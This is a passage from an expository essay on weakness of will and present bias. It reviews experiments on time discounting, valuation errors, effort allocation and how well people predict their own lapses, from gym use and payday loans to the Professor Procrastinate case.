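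The better judgement may survive in some cases and not in others. *Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* separates people who feel a conflict as they act from people who don't. Some mechanism repeatedly pulls the first group's decisions away from what they value, while the second group may overlook their longer-term goals. Levy also came to think that weakness of will has several causes, and he doubts that people can tell by introspection which one is at work.

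### Why asking people is not enough

If we ask people what they think best as they give in, their answers can make them seem akratic when they aren't, or hide that they are. Levy gives the example of Nessa, who watches Netflix while saying she ought to be working on a paper. She may be reporting what would be prudent and mistaking it for her overall verdict, much as Hare thought people do when they say "ought". In that case she isn't akratic. Someone else may reach for the cake, feel uneasy, and say it is a special occasion. If she has made this up to feel better, she sounds as though she has changed her mind although she hasn't.

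Asking people later what they judged at the moment of temptation is less reliable than asking them at the time. Read and van Leeuwen review evidence that people reconstruct their past attitudes from their present ones. A woman who thinks on Wednesday that she should have written the report is likely to remember thinking so on Tuesday evening, whether or not she thought so then.

A better measure would record the verdict just before the act and distinguish it from related opinions. Karniol and Miller came closest, because they measured how children valued a reward before and after a wait. An experimenter could also ask children at intervals during the wait which treat it would be better to end up with, all things considered. Holton would be right about the children who gave up if most of them had reversed that ranking beforehand, but if they kept it as they reached for the nearer treat, the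 result would count against Socrates's view. A comparison group that waited without questions would show whether the questions changed what children did.

The experimenter could also check the answers against something other than self-report, such as the advice a child gives to another child in exactly the same position. If she has come to think that waiting isn't worth it, she should tell the other child so. If she takes her own treat but advises the other child to wait, that is some evidence that her judgement survived, though she may think the other child is more patient than she is.

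Choices made for a later date, like those in the depletion experiments, are weak evidence of whether the better judgement survives temptation. A tempted worker who takes the chocolate and orders more for next week may have changed his general view of chocolate, or he may be misjudging next week's appetite. If he takes the chocolate but orders fruit for next week, he may be akratic, or he may be present-biased and think chocolate is best just this once. Only his judgement about which snack is best today would distinguish akrasia from present bias.

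## Does the pull of the present remain once errors of valuation are removed?

Present bias is one possible explanation when a worker who asked for an apple takes a chocolate bar a week later. For decades, though, most of the evidence for present bias came from choices about money. An experimenter might ask what sum today would be as good as $50 in a month, and what sum today would be as good as $50 in seven years. Suppose a woman answers $45 and $25. Her first answer implies that money loses 72 per cent of its value in a year, and her second implies that it loses about 9 per cent. No constant discount rate fits both answers, but a hyperbola does, and a β below 1 fits them more roughly. Because people gave answers like these in study after study, many economists took them as a direct measure of the discount function.

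The woman may have had other reasons to ask for so little today. She may doubt that the experimenter will pay, or dislike having to come back for the money. Three teams that made early and late payments equally reliable and convenient, including the one that questioned the Danish adults, found almost no time inconsistency on average. She may also have got the answer wrong because it is hard to combine a sum, a delay and her own patience into a single figure.

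### Payments that shrink

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic. They gave 500 people two sets of 18 questions. In the first set, people valued a payment of $40 to $52, due up to seven years later, in money paid sooner. In the second, they valued a payment that came immediately but had first "shrunk" several times, losing 4 per cent each time. Shrinking a payment twelve times stood in for waiting twelve months. Enke and colleagues called the second set atemporal mirrors because it reproduces the calculation that a patient, constant-rate discounter would make about delayed payments.

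Every mirror has a correct answer. A payment of $50 is worth $48 after shrinking once, $30.64 after shrinking twelve times and $1.62 after shrinking 84 times. One participant in five stood to receive a bonus that depended on the answers, so a wrong answer could lose them money. Yet people valued lightly shrunk payments too low and heavily shrunk ones far too high, which is the hyperbolic pattern. Each additional year of real delay lowered people's implied annual discount rate by 5.6 percentage points, and each additional twelve shrinkings in the mirrors lowered it by 4.8 points, or 86 per cent as much.

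When Enke and colleagues fitted the β-δ formula to the mirror answers, they recovered the correct δ of 0.96 but got a β of 0.85 instead of the true value of 1. An economist who saw only the fitted values would have diagnosed present bias in people who were not waiting for anything.

People also made an error in the mirrors that no discount function can produce. Suppose someone values $100 in six months at $80 now, and $100 in twelve months at $80 in six months. To be consistent, she should value $100 in twelve months at $64 now. People typically name a larger sum, so they look more patient about one long wait than about the same wait split in two. Enke and colleagues found this inconsistency to the same extent in the mirrors as in the questions about delay.

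Someone could make mistakes about shrinking payments and still genuinely prefer money now. People may also be worse at questions about shrinking payments than at questions about delay, because "shrunk twelve times" is an odd phrase and everybody has waited a year for something. To see whether the two sets of answers had a common source, Enke and colleagues compared each person's answers to matching questions, such as $40 in six months and $40 shrunk six times. The correlation was 0.34, after they allowed for the fact that everyone values longer delays less. That leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, but it is about as high as the correlation an earlier study found when the same people answered the same questions about delay several months apart. The common source could be a specific difficulty with repeated discounting or just carelessness with numbers. In either case,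 the answers about delay partly reflect something other than impatience.

### How sure people are of their own answers

If the hyperbolic pattern comes from mistakes, it should be strongest in people who suspect that they are making them. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people about delayed payments. After each question, they asked how certain the person was that her true valuation lay in the range she had just given. They call this doubt cognitive uncertainty, and they checked that participants understood it to concern their own valuations, not whether the money would arrive. Participants expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their answers. When the same question came up twice, they answered differently 60 per cent of the time.

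Answers given with some doubt were more hyperbolic. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the implied annual discount rate fell by a factor of 4.5 in these answers, but only by a factor of 2 in answers given with no doubt. Where people were both certain and consistent, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as much as in the remaining answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. The result was similar for vouchers for restaurant meals, which were real and valid for only seven days, so people could not simply save them for later.

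The 90 per cent figure depends on the assumption that people who are sure of their answers have the same underlying preferences as people who are not, which may be false. Someone who has already decided how she feels about waiting might be more certain of her answers and also discount more evenly. Enke and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning some people a harder task. They wrote $40 as "(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12", or disguised the dates in a similar way, and allowed 25 seconds for each decision. Average doubt rose from 21.7 to 35.2 per cent, and the answers became more hyperbolic. Difficulty can therefore cause the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it difficulty causes when the amounts and dates are written plainly.

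Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, found that people who expressed doubt were also twice as likely to change an answer when they saw professional economists' advice. Someone who merely cared more about the present would have no reason to think economists knew her preferences better than she did.

Enke and Graeber explain how doubt produces the pattern. A person who can't work out a value exactly moves towards some middling answer that she would have given without thinking, which they call the default. On average,

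stated value = λ × correct value + (1 − λ) × default

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more precisely she thinks. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the default is half of the payment. A payment of $100 that has shrunk once by 4 per cent is worth $96, but she says 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 50 = $77.60. After it has shrunk 84 times it is worth $3.24, and she says about $22. She seems wildly impatient over one month and remarkably patient over seven years, because she treats all delays as more alike than they are.

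The mistake resembles the one in Gabaix and Laibson's model, but the noise in that model comes from imagining the future, and the mirrors don't involve the future. It also differs from the error Socrates described, because these people misjudged sums of money that were all equally near.

The formula suggests a way around the problem. An experimenter can ask a woman how much money today is as good as $50 in six months, and how much money in six months is as good as $50 in twelve. She waits six months in both cases, so the difficulty of valuing a six-month wait should distort both answers equally. If she is more impatient in her first answer, the reason must be something special about today. Economists call postponing both payments by the same amount a front-end delay.

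When Enke and colleagues moved both dates later in this way, people's implied annual discount rates fell by three to four percentage points. In the mirrors, the corresponding change raised the rate by almost four points, so valuation errors can't explain the fall. The size of the effect was also unrelated to how much doubt people expressed. So some pull of the present remains, at least for money and vouchers, but it is much weaker than the pull implied by the β that economists get by fitting a curve to the whole range of delays.

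### Work instead of money

People can borrow and save money but not effort, so Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, had Berkeley students divide unpleasant work between two dates. One job was to copy rows of blurry Greek letters by clicking on a screen keyboard, and the other was to clear lines in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. Students who met all the requirements of the seven-week experiment received $100 at the end, so their pay did not depend on when they did the work.

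In the first week, students divided tasks between the second and third weeks. Each task they did in the second week removed between half a task and one and a half tasks from the third, depending on the question's exchange rate. In the second week, the researchers asked the same questions again without showing the earlier answers, then randomly chose one decision from either week to carry out. Before making any decisions, students had to do ten tasks of each kind, which reminded them how tedious the work was. This requirement also meant they had to log on for both dates even if they put all the remaining work on one.

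The 80 students in the main analysis allotted an average of 26.6 tasks to the earlier week when it lay ahead, and 24.1 when it arrived. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β for this work at 0.888. The same students also divided sums of money between dates, with immediate payments made in cash on the spot. For money, β was 0.974 over all the delays and 0.988 over three-week delays, and the researchers could not distinguish the latter from 1. Students' β for work was almost uncorrelated with their β for money (−0.05).

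A β of 0.888 is a mild bias. With that β, the woman with the unwritten report would write it, and would put off only a report that brought less than about 6.8 units. The students varied a good deal around this average. By the researchers' measure, 56 per cent were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent had the opposite bias and did more on the day than they had planned.

The students who moved work out of the present also seem to have known that they tended to do this. In the fourth week, Augenblick and colleagues offered everyone the chance to make their advance decision almost certain to count, rather than the one they would make on the day. When this cost nothing, 59 per cent accepted. Those who accepted had earlier cut their planned work by 3.6 tasks on average when it became immediate, compared with 0.9 for those who declined. Random errors would not lead the people who revised their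 plans to want protection from revising them. But hardly anyone would pay even 25 cents for it, so the wish was not strong.

Other studies have found present bias for money. *How Soon is Now?* estimates β between 0.902 and 0.924, but only when people received their money immediately after the session rather than later the same day. Cheung, Tymula and Wang found strong present bias for both money and food among 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families, and the two were moderately correlated. People who have little money may treat it more like food, since they are likely to spend it soon and can't easily borrow. That would explain the contrast with the Berkeley students. Prompt payment alone does not explain it, because Augenblick and colleagues also paid cash on the spot.

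### People who would rather get it over with

Present bias predicts that people will delay unpleasant work. Freeman and Laughren (2024), in *Task completion without commitment*, found that most of their 82 participants did the opposite. The participants, recruited through a Canadian university, each had to complete a batch of Greek-copying chores on one of several days to earn $25. A typical batch had 20 chores, each taking a little over a minute. For many different schedules, participants chose between doing the whole batch that day and leaving it for a later day.

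In choices between two dates, participants chose to work on the earlier one 78 per cent of the time. They did so about half the time even when waiting would have reduced the work. Offered 25 chores today or 16 in two days, 43 per cent preferred the 25, which meant about eleven extra minutes of copying. Freeman and Laughren fitted the β-δ model and got a β of 1.54. Taken literally, that means people gave tomorrow's effort about one and a half times the weight of today's. Fifty of the 82 participants never made a time-inconsistent choice, and 29 of those 50 always worked on the first available day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, also found that over half of his participants chose consistently when asked about money in successive weeks.

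Freeman and Laughren don't believe that people care more about the future than the present. They consider several other explanations, such as dread of the work, or a wish to avoid having to remember it or decide again the next day. Reminders and a compulsory daily login should have removed most of the burden of remembering. Participants who put the work off on the second day had fewer decisions left to repeat than on the first, but they were no more willing to put it off then. Dread could make people finish early, but it should also have made the Berkeley students bring work forward, and on average they moved it back.

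Freeman and Laughren find it most plausible that people like to get a task started. In their experiment, starting a batch meant finishing it, so someone with this urge had to do everything at once. The Berkeley students could satisfy the urge by doing some tasks today and leave the rest for next week. Experiments by Rosenbaum and colleagues on quite different tasks support this explanation, but Freeman and Laughren call it somewhat unsatisfying because it is separate from other theories of choice over time.

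Their result shows that β, as experimenters measure it, reflects everything that makes people favour one date over another, including motives the model leaves out. Someone who fills in a tedious form at once and someone who leaves it for a month might give tomorrow the same weight and differ only in how much an unfinished job bothers them. The result does not refute present bias, since one motive can hide another.

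### When the choice is certain to count

Most experiments ask people many questions and carry out one of their answers at random, to give them a reason to take each question seriously. Any single choice will therefore probably have no effect. When someone says she would rather work less today, she is choosing a small chance of less work today. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, suspected that this weakens the attraction of the immediate option.

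People may be drawn to the present partly because only present things are certain. In an earlier experiment by Keren and Roelofsma with imaginary money, 82 per cent of people preferred $50 now to $55 in four weeks, but only 37 per cent preferred $50 in 26 weeks to $55 in 30, an ordinary preference reversal. When each payment had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving, 39 per cent chose the $50 now and 33 per cent chose it in 26 weeks, so the reversal almost vanished. Making both payments uncertain reduced the preference for the immediate $50 about as much as delaying both by 26 weeks.

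Reddinger recruited workers from an online marketplace for small jobs to count the zeros in strings of digits. On a Monday, they divided 360 of these tasks between that Wednesday and the following one, and on the first Wednesday they made the decisions again. In the ordinary version, each decision had a one-in-ten chance of taking effect. In another version, the workers knew in advance which exchange rate between the two days would apply. Those whose Wednesday decision would count learned this before they made it, so they knew their choice would determine how much they did that day.

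For the 180 workers who finished, Reddinger estimated β at 0.895 in the ordinary version, almost exactly the Berkeley figure, and at 0.281 when the decision was certain to count. A woman with a β of 0.281 would not write her report unless it brought more than 21 units of benefit for 6 units of effort. Many of these workers planned on Monday to do a fair amount of work on Wednesday, but when Wednesday came they chose to do almost none.

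The estimate of 0.281 is very imprecise, with a standard error of 0.190, so any value from zero to about 0.65 is compatible with the data. Reddinger could use only two choices from each worker in this version, and had to take his estimates of their patience and of how fast effort becomes burdensome from the ordinary version. Complete certainty may not be necessary for a low β, since β was 0.336 when workers knew the exchange rate but their choices had only an even chance of counting, because they did not know which day's decision would apply. Still, the difference between the ordinary version and the certain one is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. If it holds up in larger samples, most laboratory experiments have understated the pull of the present, because the uncertainty in their designs weakened it.

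Valuation errors don't readily explain this result. Reddinger kept the same screens and questions in every version, so that the decisions looked equally complicated. Workers who knew which question would count should, if anything, have thought harder about it. If impatience is mostly a mistake, their Wednesday choices should have moved closer to their Monday plans.

### Pooled estimates

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies to give a steadier estimate than any one of them. Researchers can also use it to check for selective reporting, which happens when researchers and journals publish results that show an effect and leave out those that don't. If studies with small samples and large errors report the strongest present bias, this is probably because similar studies with weaker results were never published.

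Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) pooled 28 studies that, like the Berkeley experiment, let people divide a budget between dates. According to Reddinger's summary, they found no present bias for money and, after correcting for selective reporting, a β between 0.90 and 0.99 for work. According to Freeman and Laughren, the uncorrected average for work was 0.88 over nine studies, and the less precise studies of work tended to report lower values of β. They describe the selective reporting as modest. But a corrected β near 0.99 would leave almost no bias, while 0.90 would leave most of the uncorrected bias, so the answer depends on which correction method one trusts.

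Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, included 86 studies, many of which used other methods. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β for money at 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For everything other than money, they estimated 0.750 (0.643 to 0.857) and found no sign of selective reporting. Present bias was stronger for work than for money, but weaker than for things people consume, such as food.

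With a β of 0.750, the woman with the report would have no preference between writing it and leaving it unwritten. The pooled estimate of present bias is therefore strong enough to upset plans that are only moderately worthwhile, but too weak to explain why someone puts off a task whose benefit is several times its burden.

Cheung and colleagues give firmer evidence than Imai's group because they cover more kinds of reward, but averaging can't correct an error that most of the studies share. Many estimates for money come from fitting a curve to answers about different delays. That method also gave a β of 0.85 in the mirrors, which involved no delay. The dilution Reddinger describes would push the estimates the other way. Studies of work and food usually compare a plan with a later choice, which raises a different problem.

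### When a changed choice proves nothing

A woman who planned on Monday to write on Tuesday may change her mind because she slept badly or learned that her manager is away. One such case proves nothing about her, so researchers have relied on averages. They reason that if people revise their plans towards the tempting option far more often than away from it, random events can't be the explanation, because they should push in both directions equally often.

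Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that this reasoning is wrong. They imagine people with identical tastes who, on four days out of five, value an unhealthy snack 1 unit more than a healthy one. On one day in five they have overeaten, and they value the healthy snack 5 units more. When they order a week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be, so they all order the healthy snack, which is better by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 units on average. When the day comes, 80 per cent want to change to the unhealthy one. They forecast correctly and give no extra weight to the present, yet their choices look like those of Read and van Leeuwen's office workers.

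The example works because choices show which option people prefer but not by how much, and a plan has to allow for rare occasions when the difference is large. Strack and Taubinsky prove a general result for choices along a single scale, such as how many tasks to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. Someone with accurate expectations and no present bias could have produced the data unless the preference between some pair of options always reverses between the plan and the day. Even among the fruit-choosers, only 82 per cent switched when hungry, so their choices don't meet that condition. The proof also covers forecasting errors, so we can't tell from a person's plans and revisions alone whether she regularly underestimates how tired she will be or forecasts well and had bad luck.

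They also calculated what β would be in an experiment resembling the Berkeley one, in which people plan to do half of the work on a given day but choose to do 45 per cent on average when the day comes. The value of β depends on what people learned that day about how hard the work would be, and on whether the burden rises with the square or the cube of the amount of work.

| What people learn on the day | β if burden rises with the square | β if burden rises with the cube |
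|---|---|---|
| How hard work will be today and next week | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| How hard work will be today only | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| How hard work will be next week only | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| How hard today is, when trouble tends to fade by next week | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| How hard today is, when trouble tends to grow by next week | 1.53 | 8.17 |

All ten values fit the same observations perfectly. The standard method uses the assumptions in the top row, but nothing in the choices shows that they are correct. Strack and Taubinsky checked the Berkeley data and found that evidence on who accepts commitment does not narrow the range much either. They also found that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in how much people revise their plans. Most of the variation seems to come from passing circumstances, as one would expect if news and moods matter a great deal.

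This shows that a time-consistent explanation is always available, not that it is likely. In the snack example, the rare and strong feeling has to favour the healthy option. To explain all the evidence without present bias or bad forecasting, such feelings would have to favour the sensible option in the same lopsided way for fruit, Greek copying and counting zeros, and nobody has given a reason to expect that. The result casts more doubt on the exact figures than on the general conclusion that something pulls people towards the present. Most of the problem also does not apply to Reddinger's comparison, because workers were randomly assigned to versions, so bad nights and busy days should have been about equally common in each. His figure of 0.281 is as uncertain as the others, but the gap between the versions is harder to attribute to news.

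Watching when people finish a task is even less informative. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider a person who decides each day whether to do a task before a deadline, and whose net benefit from doing it varies from day to day. Suppose she must file a form by tomorrow. Filing takes 2 units of effort on a free evening and 6 on a busy one, and each evening is equally likely to be free or busy. If she waits, she expects to spend 4. A patient woman therefore files today if she is free and otherwise waits. A woman with a β of 0.7 counts tomorrow's expected effort as 2.8, so she makes the same choice. In a large group of either kind, half file on the first evening and half at the deadline.

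Heidhues and Strack prove that this holds generally. A person's chance of finishing, if she has not already done so, rises as the deadline approaches. For any record that shows such a rise, and any value of β, some pattern of good and bad days would lead a person with that β to behave that way, whether she foresees her bias completely or not at all. A rush of tax returns in the last week is therefore not evidence of present bias, because patient people waiting for a free evening would also produce one.

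Some designs avoid these difficulties. With a front-end delay, researchers ask both questions on the same day, so no news can arrive between them. This also avoids the problem of valuation errors, but it shows only how people weigh two distant dates today, not whether they will change their minds later. Strack and Taubinsky recommend asking people to state a price in something whose value to them is unlikely to change in the meantime, such as money they will receive much later. In their example, everyone would pay up to 0.2 units in advance to have the healthy snack. On the day, four-fifths would pay 1 unit for the unhealthy one and one-fifth would pay 5 for the healthy one. The average is still 0.2 in favour of the healthy snack, which correctly indicates that nobody is inconsistent, although most people switched. With present bias, the average would shift towards the tempting option on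 the day.

Strack and Taubinsky think that a few recent experiments meet this condition, including one by Augenblick and Rabin, who asked people how much unpleasant work they would do for money paid later and estimated β at 0.83. Even a shift in the average price has two possible causes. People may give extra weight to immediate effort, or they may consistently underestimate how tedious the work will be. The Berkeley students did ten tasks before every decision, which makes underestimation less likely because they had just been reminded what the work was like.

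## Do people foresee their own lapses?

The Berkeley students who put off work when the time came to do it were also keener than the others to make their advance plans binding, so some of them seem to have known that they tended to put work off. Suppose the woman with the report thinks on Monday that she should write it on Tuesday, predicts that she won't, and doesn't. She has made no mistake about the report or about herself, so a bad forecast can't explain why she doesn't write it. If she instead expects to write it and is surprised every time she doesn't, her wrong forecast may cause much of the harm, because it stops her from planning around the lapse. It still wouldn't explain why she prefers television when Tuesday comes.

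### Predicting how much one will work

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, followed 100 participants over seven weeks. At various wages, participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do immediately and how many to do on several later dates. They also predicted how many they would choose when those dates came. They chose 10 to 12 per cent fewer tasks for the present than for any future date, which gives a present-bias parameter (β) of 0.83. Participants failed to predict most of this difference, and Augenblick and Rabin estimate that they understood no more than 24 per cent of their present bias. Another version of the paper gives a figure of 9 to 18 per cent.

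A person's β̂ is the β she expects to have later. Suppose the woman with the report has a β of 0.83 and understands 24 per cent of her bias, which gives her a β̂ of about 0.96. In advance, any report that brings more than 6 units looks worth writing to her. On the evening itself she will write only those that bring more than 6 / 0.83, or about 7.2, but she expects to write any that brings more than 6 / 0.96, or 6.25. She will therefore break her plan for every report worth between 6 and 7.2 units, but foresee this only for those worth less than 6.25, about a fifth of the range.

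Participants also wanted to do 4 to 12 per cent fewer tasks when Augenblick and Rabin asked them just after they had worked than just before. Present tiredness should not affect decisions about later dates, so this difference is a sign of projection bias. Because of this bias, someone who plans while fresh will overestimate her later willingness to work even if she gives the present no extra weight.

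### Seeing it in other people

In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2016) surveyed a class of 57 accounting students, asking when they would email their instructor the name of a company to analyse. The deadline was more than two months away, but students had a reason to write early because no two could have the same company. On average, they expected to write 22 days before the deadline and their classmates to write 9 days before it. The actual average was 7 days before, and about a quarter of the students missed the deadline. Students gained nothing by predicting correctly, so some may have said when they hoped to write themselves but when they expected their classmates to write.

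Fedyk's laboratory experiment reduces this worry because it paid half of the participants for accurate predictions, and the payment made no detectable difference. Over four weeks, 198 people chose how many one-minute rounds to do of a dull task, which was to press a key whenever an asterisk appeared. They chose about 30 rounds when the work was for a later week and 26.5 when it was for the same day. Those who predicted their own same-day choices expected a drop of only about half a round, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those who predicted other people's choices expected a drop of about 1.4 rounds, which is less than half the true drop but shows they knew that people put work off.

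The published version, *Asymmetric Naïveté* (2025), estimates that participants had a β of 0.82, believed that others had 0.87, and believed that they themselves had 1.03. Participants who thought they were less present-biased than others also tended to think they would enjoy the task more and have more free time than others. Part of what looks like ignorance of their own bias may therefore be an ordinary error in predicting how much they would enjoy the task or how much free time they would have.

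People can misjudge others as well as themselves. In Gagnon-Bartsch's experiment in *Failures in Forecasting*, people who were not yet tired substantially overestimated how willing tired workers would be to continue. Forecasts were generally accurate only for workers in the same state as the forecaster. Workers also mispredicted their own future willingness.

### Effort and money apart

In Augenblick and Rabin's and Fedyk's laboratory experiments, people worked first and were paid later, and the researchers assumed that each person had one β, and one belief about it, for both work and money. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, object that this assumption obscures what a prediction measures. Suppose a worker predicts on Monday how much work she will choose on Tuesday to do that day. When she chooses, the effort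 will be immediate and count in full, while the pay will still be in the future and be weighted by her β for money. To predict correctly, she needs to foresee only that β. Her awareness of her β for effort affects her prediction when she predicts on Monday how much work she will agree on Tuesday to do on Wednesday.

Cerrone and colleagues recruited people to take part on three consecutive days through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. They paid everyone on the evening of the third day, so the pay was immediate for choices made that day and delayed for earlier ones. This let them estimate the two kinds of bias separately. Their main analysis covers the 80 people left after they removed those who did not finish and those whose choices were least orderly.

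People chose 4.2 fewer tasks, or 14 per cent, for the same day than for a later day. They predicted a difference of 3.1 tasks, or 10 per cent, which suggests that they foresaw about three-quarters of their bias. The fitted values of β and β̂ imply about 60 per cent. But when Cerrone and colleagues applied Augenblick and Rabin's method of comparing individuals, they got about 26 per cent for the same people. The sample is too small to settle how much of their bias people foresaw. In the main model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for β̂ over effort runs from 0.53 to 1.07, which is compatible with full awareness and with none.

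| Experiment | Actual β | β people expected of themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 0.81–0.84 | 1.00–1.01 |
| Fedyk | 0.82–0.86 | 1.03–1.05 |
| Cerrone and colleagues, effort | 0.70–0.79 | 0.80–0.88 |
| Cerrone and colleagues, money | 0.93–1.09 | 0.95–1.04 |

People showed little average bias to foresee in decisions about money, since about as many leaned towards the present as away from it. Their awareness of bias in one domain was only weakly correlated with their awareness in the other, at 0.30.

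The assumption of a single β doesn't explain why participants in the earlier studies look less aware, because people looked more aware when Cerrone and colleagues imposed it on their own data. A likelier reason is that Cerrone and colleagues' participants predicted choices they would make the next day, while those in the earlier studies predicted at least a week ahead. Fedyk also asked for predictions on the same screen as choices about future work, which may have led people to give similar answers to both.

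It is hard to design payments that reward honest self-forecasts. Cerrone and colleagues paid people 20p if a randomly drawn prediction was within two "jobs" (the units of work they chose) of their actual choice. The average shift between advance and same-day choices was only half a job, so the bonus gave people little reason to predict it. A large bonus would create a different problem, because people could predict that they will work hard and then do so to collect the money. Augenblick and Rabin varied the bonus from $0.25 to $8.25 and found no effect on predictions or choices, which suggests that neither problem distorted their results much.

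### Gyms, loans and phones

In a 2006 study of American health clubs by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month. That came to more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. Someone who foresaw their own reluctance to go might still choose a flat fee, so that each visit would feel free on the day. But in a small survey, gym members expected to go about 9.5 times a month, more than twice the actual rate. People on monthly contracts, who paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, were also 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had committed to a year. They had probably expected to cancel sooner than they did.

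*What Do We Know About Our Future Selves?* (Acland, 2009) reports an experiment that Acland and Matthew Levy ran with 120 Berkeley students and staff who said they had never gone to a gym regularly. Some were paid to go for a month. Participants predicted how often they would go in later weeks and bid for coupons that would pay them for each visit in those weeks. They overestimated their attendance by about a factor of three.

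Acland expresses such a gap in money. Suppose a visit costs $8 worth of bother now and brings $10 worth of health later. A woman with a β of 0.7 values the health at $7 on the day, so she stays at home. If she expects her β to be 0.9, she predicts that she will value it at $9 and go. A payment of $2 a visit would make her act as she predicted, so $2 measures her naivety. This assumes that she predicts the bother correctly. If she knew her β but expected only $6 worth of bother, she would also wrongly predict that she would go.

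Acland found signs of that error as well. Participants' predictions were closer to the truth after the month than before it, although both sets were about future weeks. Acland concludes that they had also misjudged something else, such as how busy they would be. They made the first predictions in the second week of term, when that is easy to underestimate. Participants also made a small error in the other direction, as those who got into the habit of going had not fully foreseen that they would.

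Payday borrowers, who take out small, expensive loans due on their next payday, predict their own behaviour much better. Hunt Allcott, Joshua Kim, Dmitry Taubinsky and Jonathan Zinman asked customers of a large American lender how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks. The average answer was about 70 per cent, and about 74 per cent did. These borrowers were also willing to pay a premium for a reward paid only if they stayed out of debt, which makes sense if they expected to be tempted and wanted help. Failure to foresee that they would borrow again therefore cannot explain why most of them did.

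Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found something similar for phones. Their participants spent roughly two and a half hours a day on social media and similar apps, and underestimated their future use by only a few minutes a day. When the researchers let them set limits on their own screen time, their use fell substantially. Better self-forecasts would not solve the problem for people who already predict their use this well and still cut it when they can limit themselves.

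Some of these forecasts are harder to make than others. A borrower or a heavy phone user can assume that the next eight weeks will be like the last eight, but someone who has just decided to take up exercise is predicting a change and has no record of the new behaviour to consult.

### Does experience close the gap?

Among the payday borrowers, the least experienced quarter underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the others were right on average. The difference may come from learning, but the study compared different people rather than following the same people over time, so the most experienced borrowers may simply be those who always expected to need loans. Acland followed the same people and found that their predictions improved within a month, though they may have learned more about their timetables than about themselves. Phone users, despite their extensive practice,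 kept slightly underestimating their use from one survey to the next.

Fedyk's students show that experience can teach people about others without changing their view of themselves. After years of watching both their classmates and themselves leave assignments until the last minute, they predicted the class's behaviour almost exactly, but their predictions of their own behaviour were off by about two weeks. In the laboratory, where participants had never seen others choose how much of an odd task to do, they underestimated other people's bias as well as their own.

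People may overestimate their future self-control partly because they misremember their past behaviour. Sial, Sydnor and Taubinsky (2023), in *Biased Memory and Perceptions of Self-Control*, found that people overestimated both their past and future gym visits, and were better at recalling days they had gone than days they hadn't. Those who overestimated their past visits most also overestimated their future visits most, and were willing to pay less for incentives to go more often. Experience can't correct a forecast if people remember mainly their successes. The correlation doesn't show that bad memory causes bad forecasts, because a flattering view of oneself could distort both. Experiments that show people their own records test for a causal link more directly.

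People may also benefit from thinking well of themselves. In *Optimal Time-Inconsistent Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2016) develop a theory in which optimistic plans are the best beliefs to hold when all their effects are considered. The theory predicts that people will be less optimistic about how long a task will take when they are paid to predict accurately, as earlier experiments on the planning fallacy found. But payment did not change people's forecasts of their own work in Fedyk's experiment or in Augenblick and Rabin's. Either the payments were too small, or people sincerely expected to work as much as they said.

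Cobb-Clark, Dahmann and colleagues examined whether people with limited self-control benefit from being aware of it. They classified people by comparing their ideal weight, the weight they expected to be in a year, and their actual weight a year later. Among people with limited self-control, those who anticipated it had better health and well-being. For activities with immediate costs and later benefits, awareness made up entirely for the lack of self-control. Cerrone and colleagues point out that the classification can be wrong, since someone who expects to miss her ideal weight may not care much about reaching it.

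### Planning on one's own failure

A person who does foresee a lapse must decide what to do about it. Philosophers discuss this through the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter introduced in 1986. He has been invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and nothing would prevent him from doing so. But he knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one.

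Suppose an excellent review is worth 10, an adequate one 6, and none 0. If he thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he would write the excellent review if he accepted, accepting is worth 2 and declining is worth 6, so he should decline. He should accept only if the chance is above 60 per cent. Many people find this sensible, but others think it excuses him too easily, because whether he writes the review is up to him.

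In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White sets out and answers an argument by the philosopher Berislav Marušić. Marušić holds that someone who consults the evidence about her own future choice treats a matter that is up to her as though it were not, which he calls epistemic evasion. White agrees that there is something wrong with a man who comes into money, admits that he ought to save it, and remarks that he will probably gamble it away. But White denies that prediction is always evasive. Suppose you know that calling your mother on Mother's Day usually ends with you saying something cruel. If you send an email instead, you are admitting that no resolution you make now will settle what you say later, but you aren't denying that the cruel words would be your own choice.

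White accepts a narrower ban, which rules out predicting the choice you are now making but not a later one. When you are deciding whether to get up, the probability that you will stay in bed is no reason for or against staying, because you are about to settle the question yourself. Procrastinate's forecast is allowed, because he is deciding whether to accept and predicting whether he will later write.

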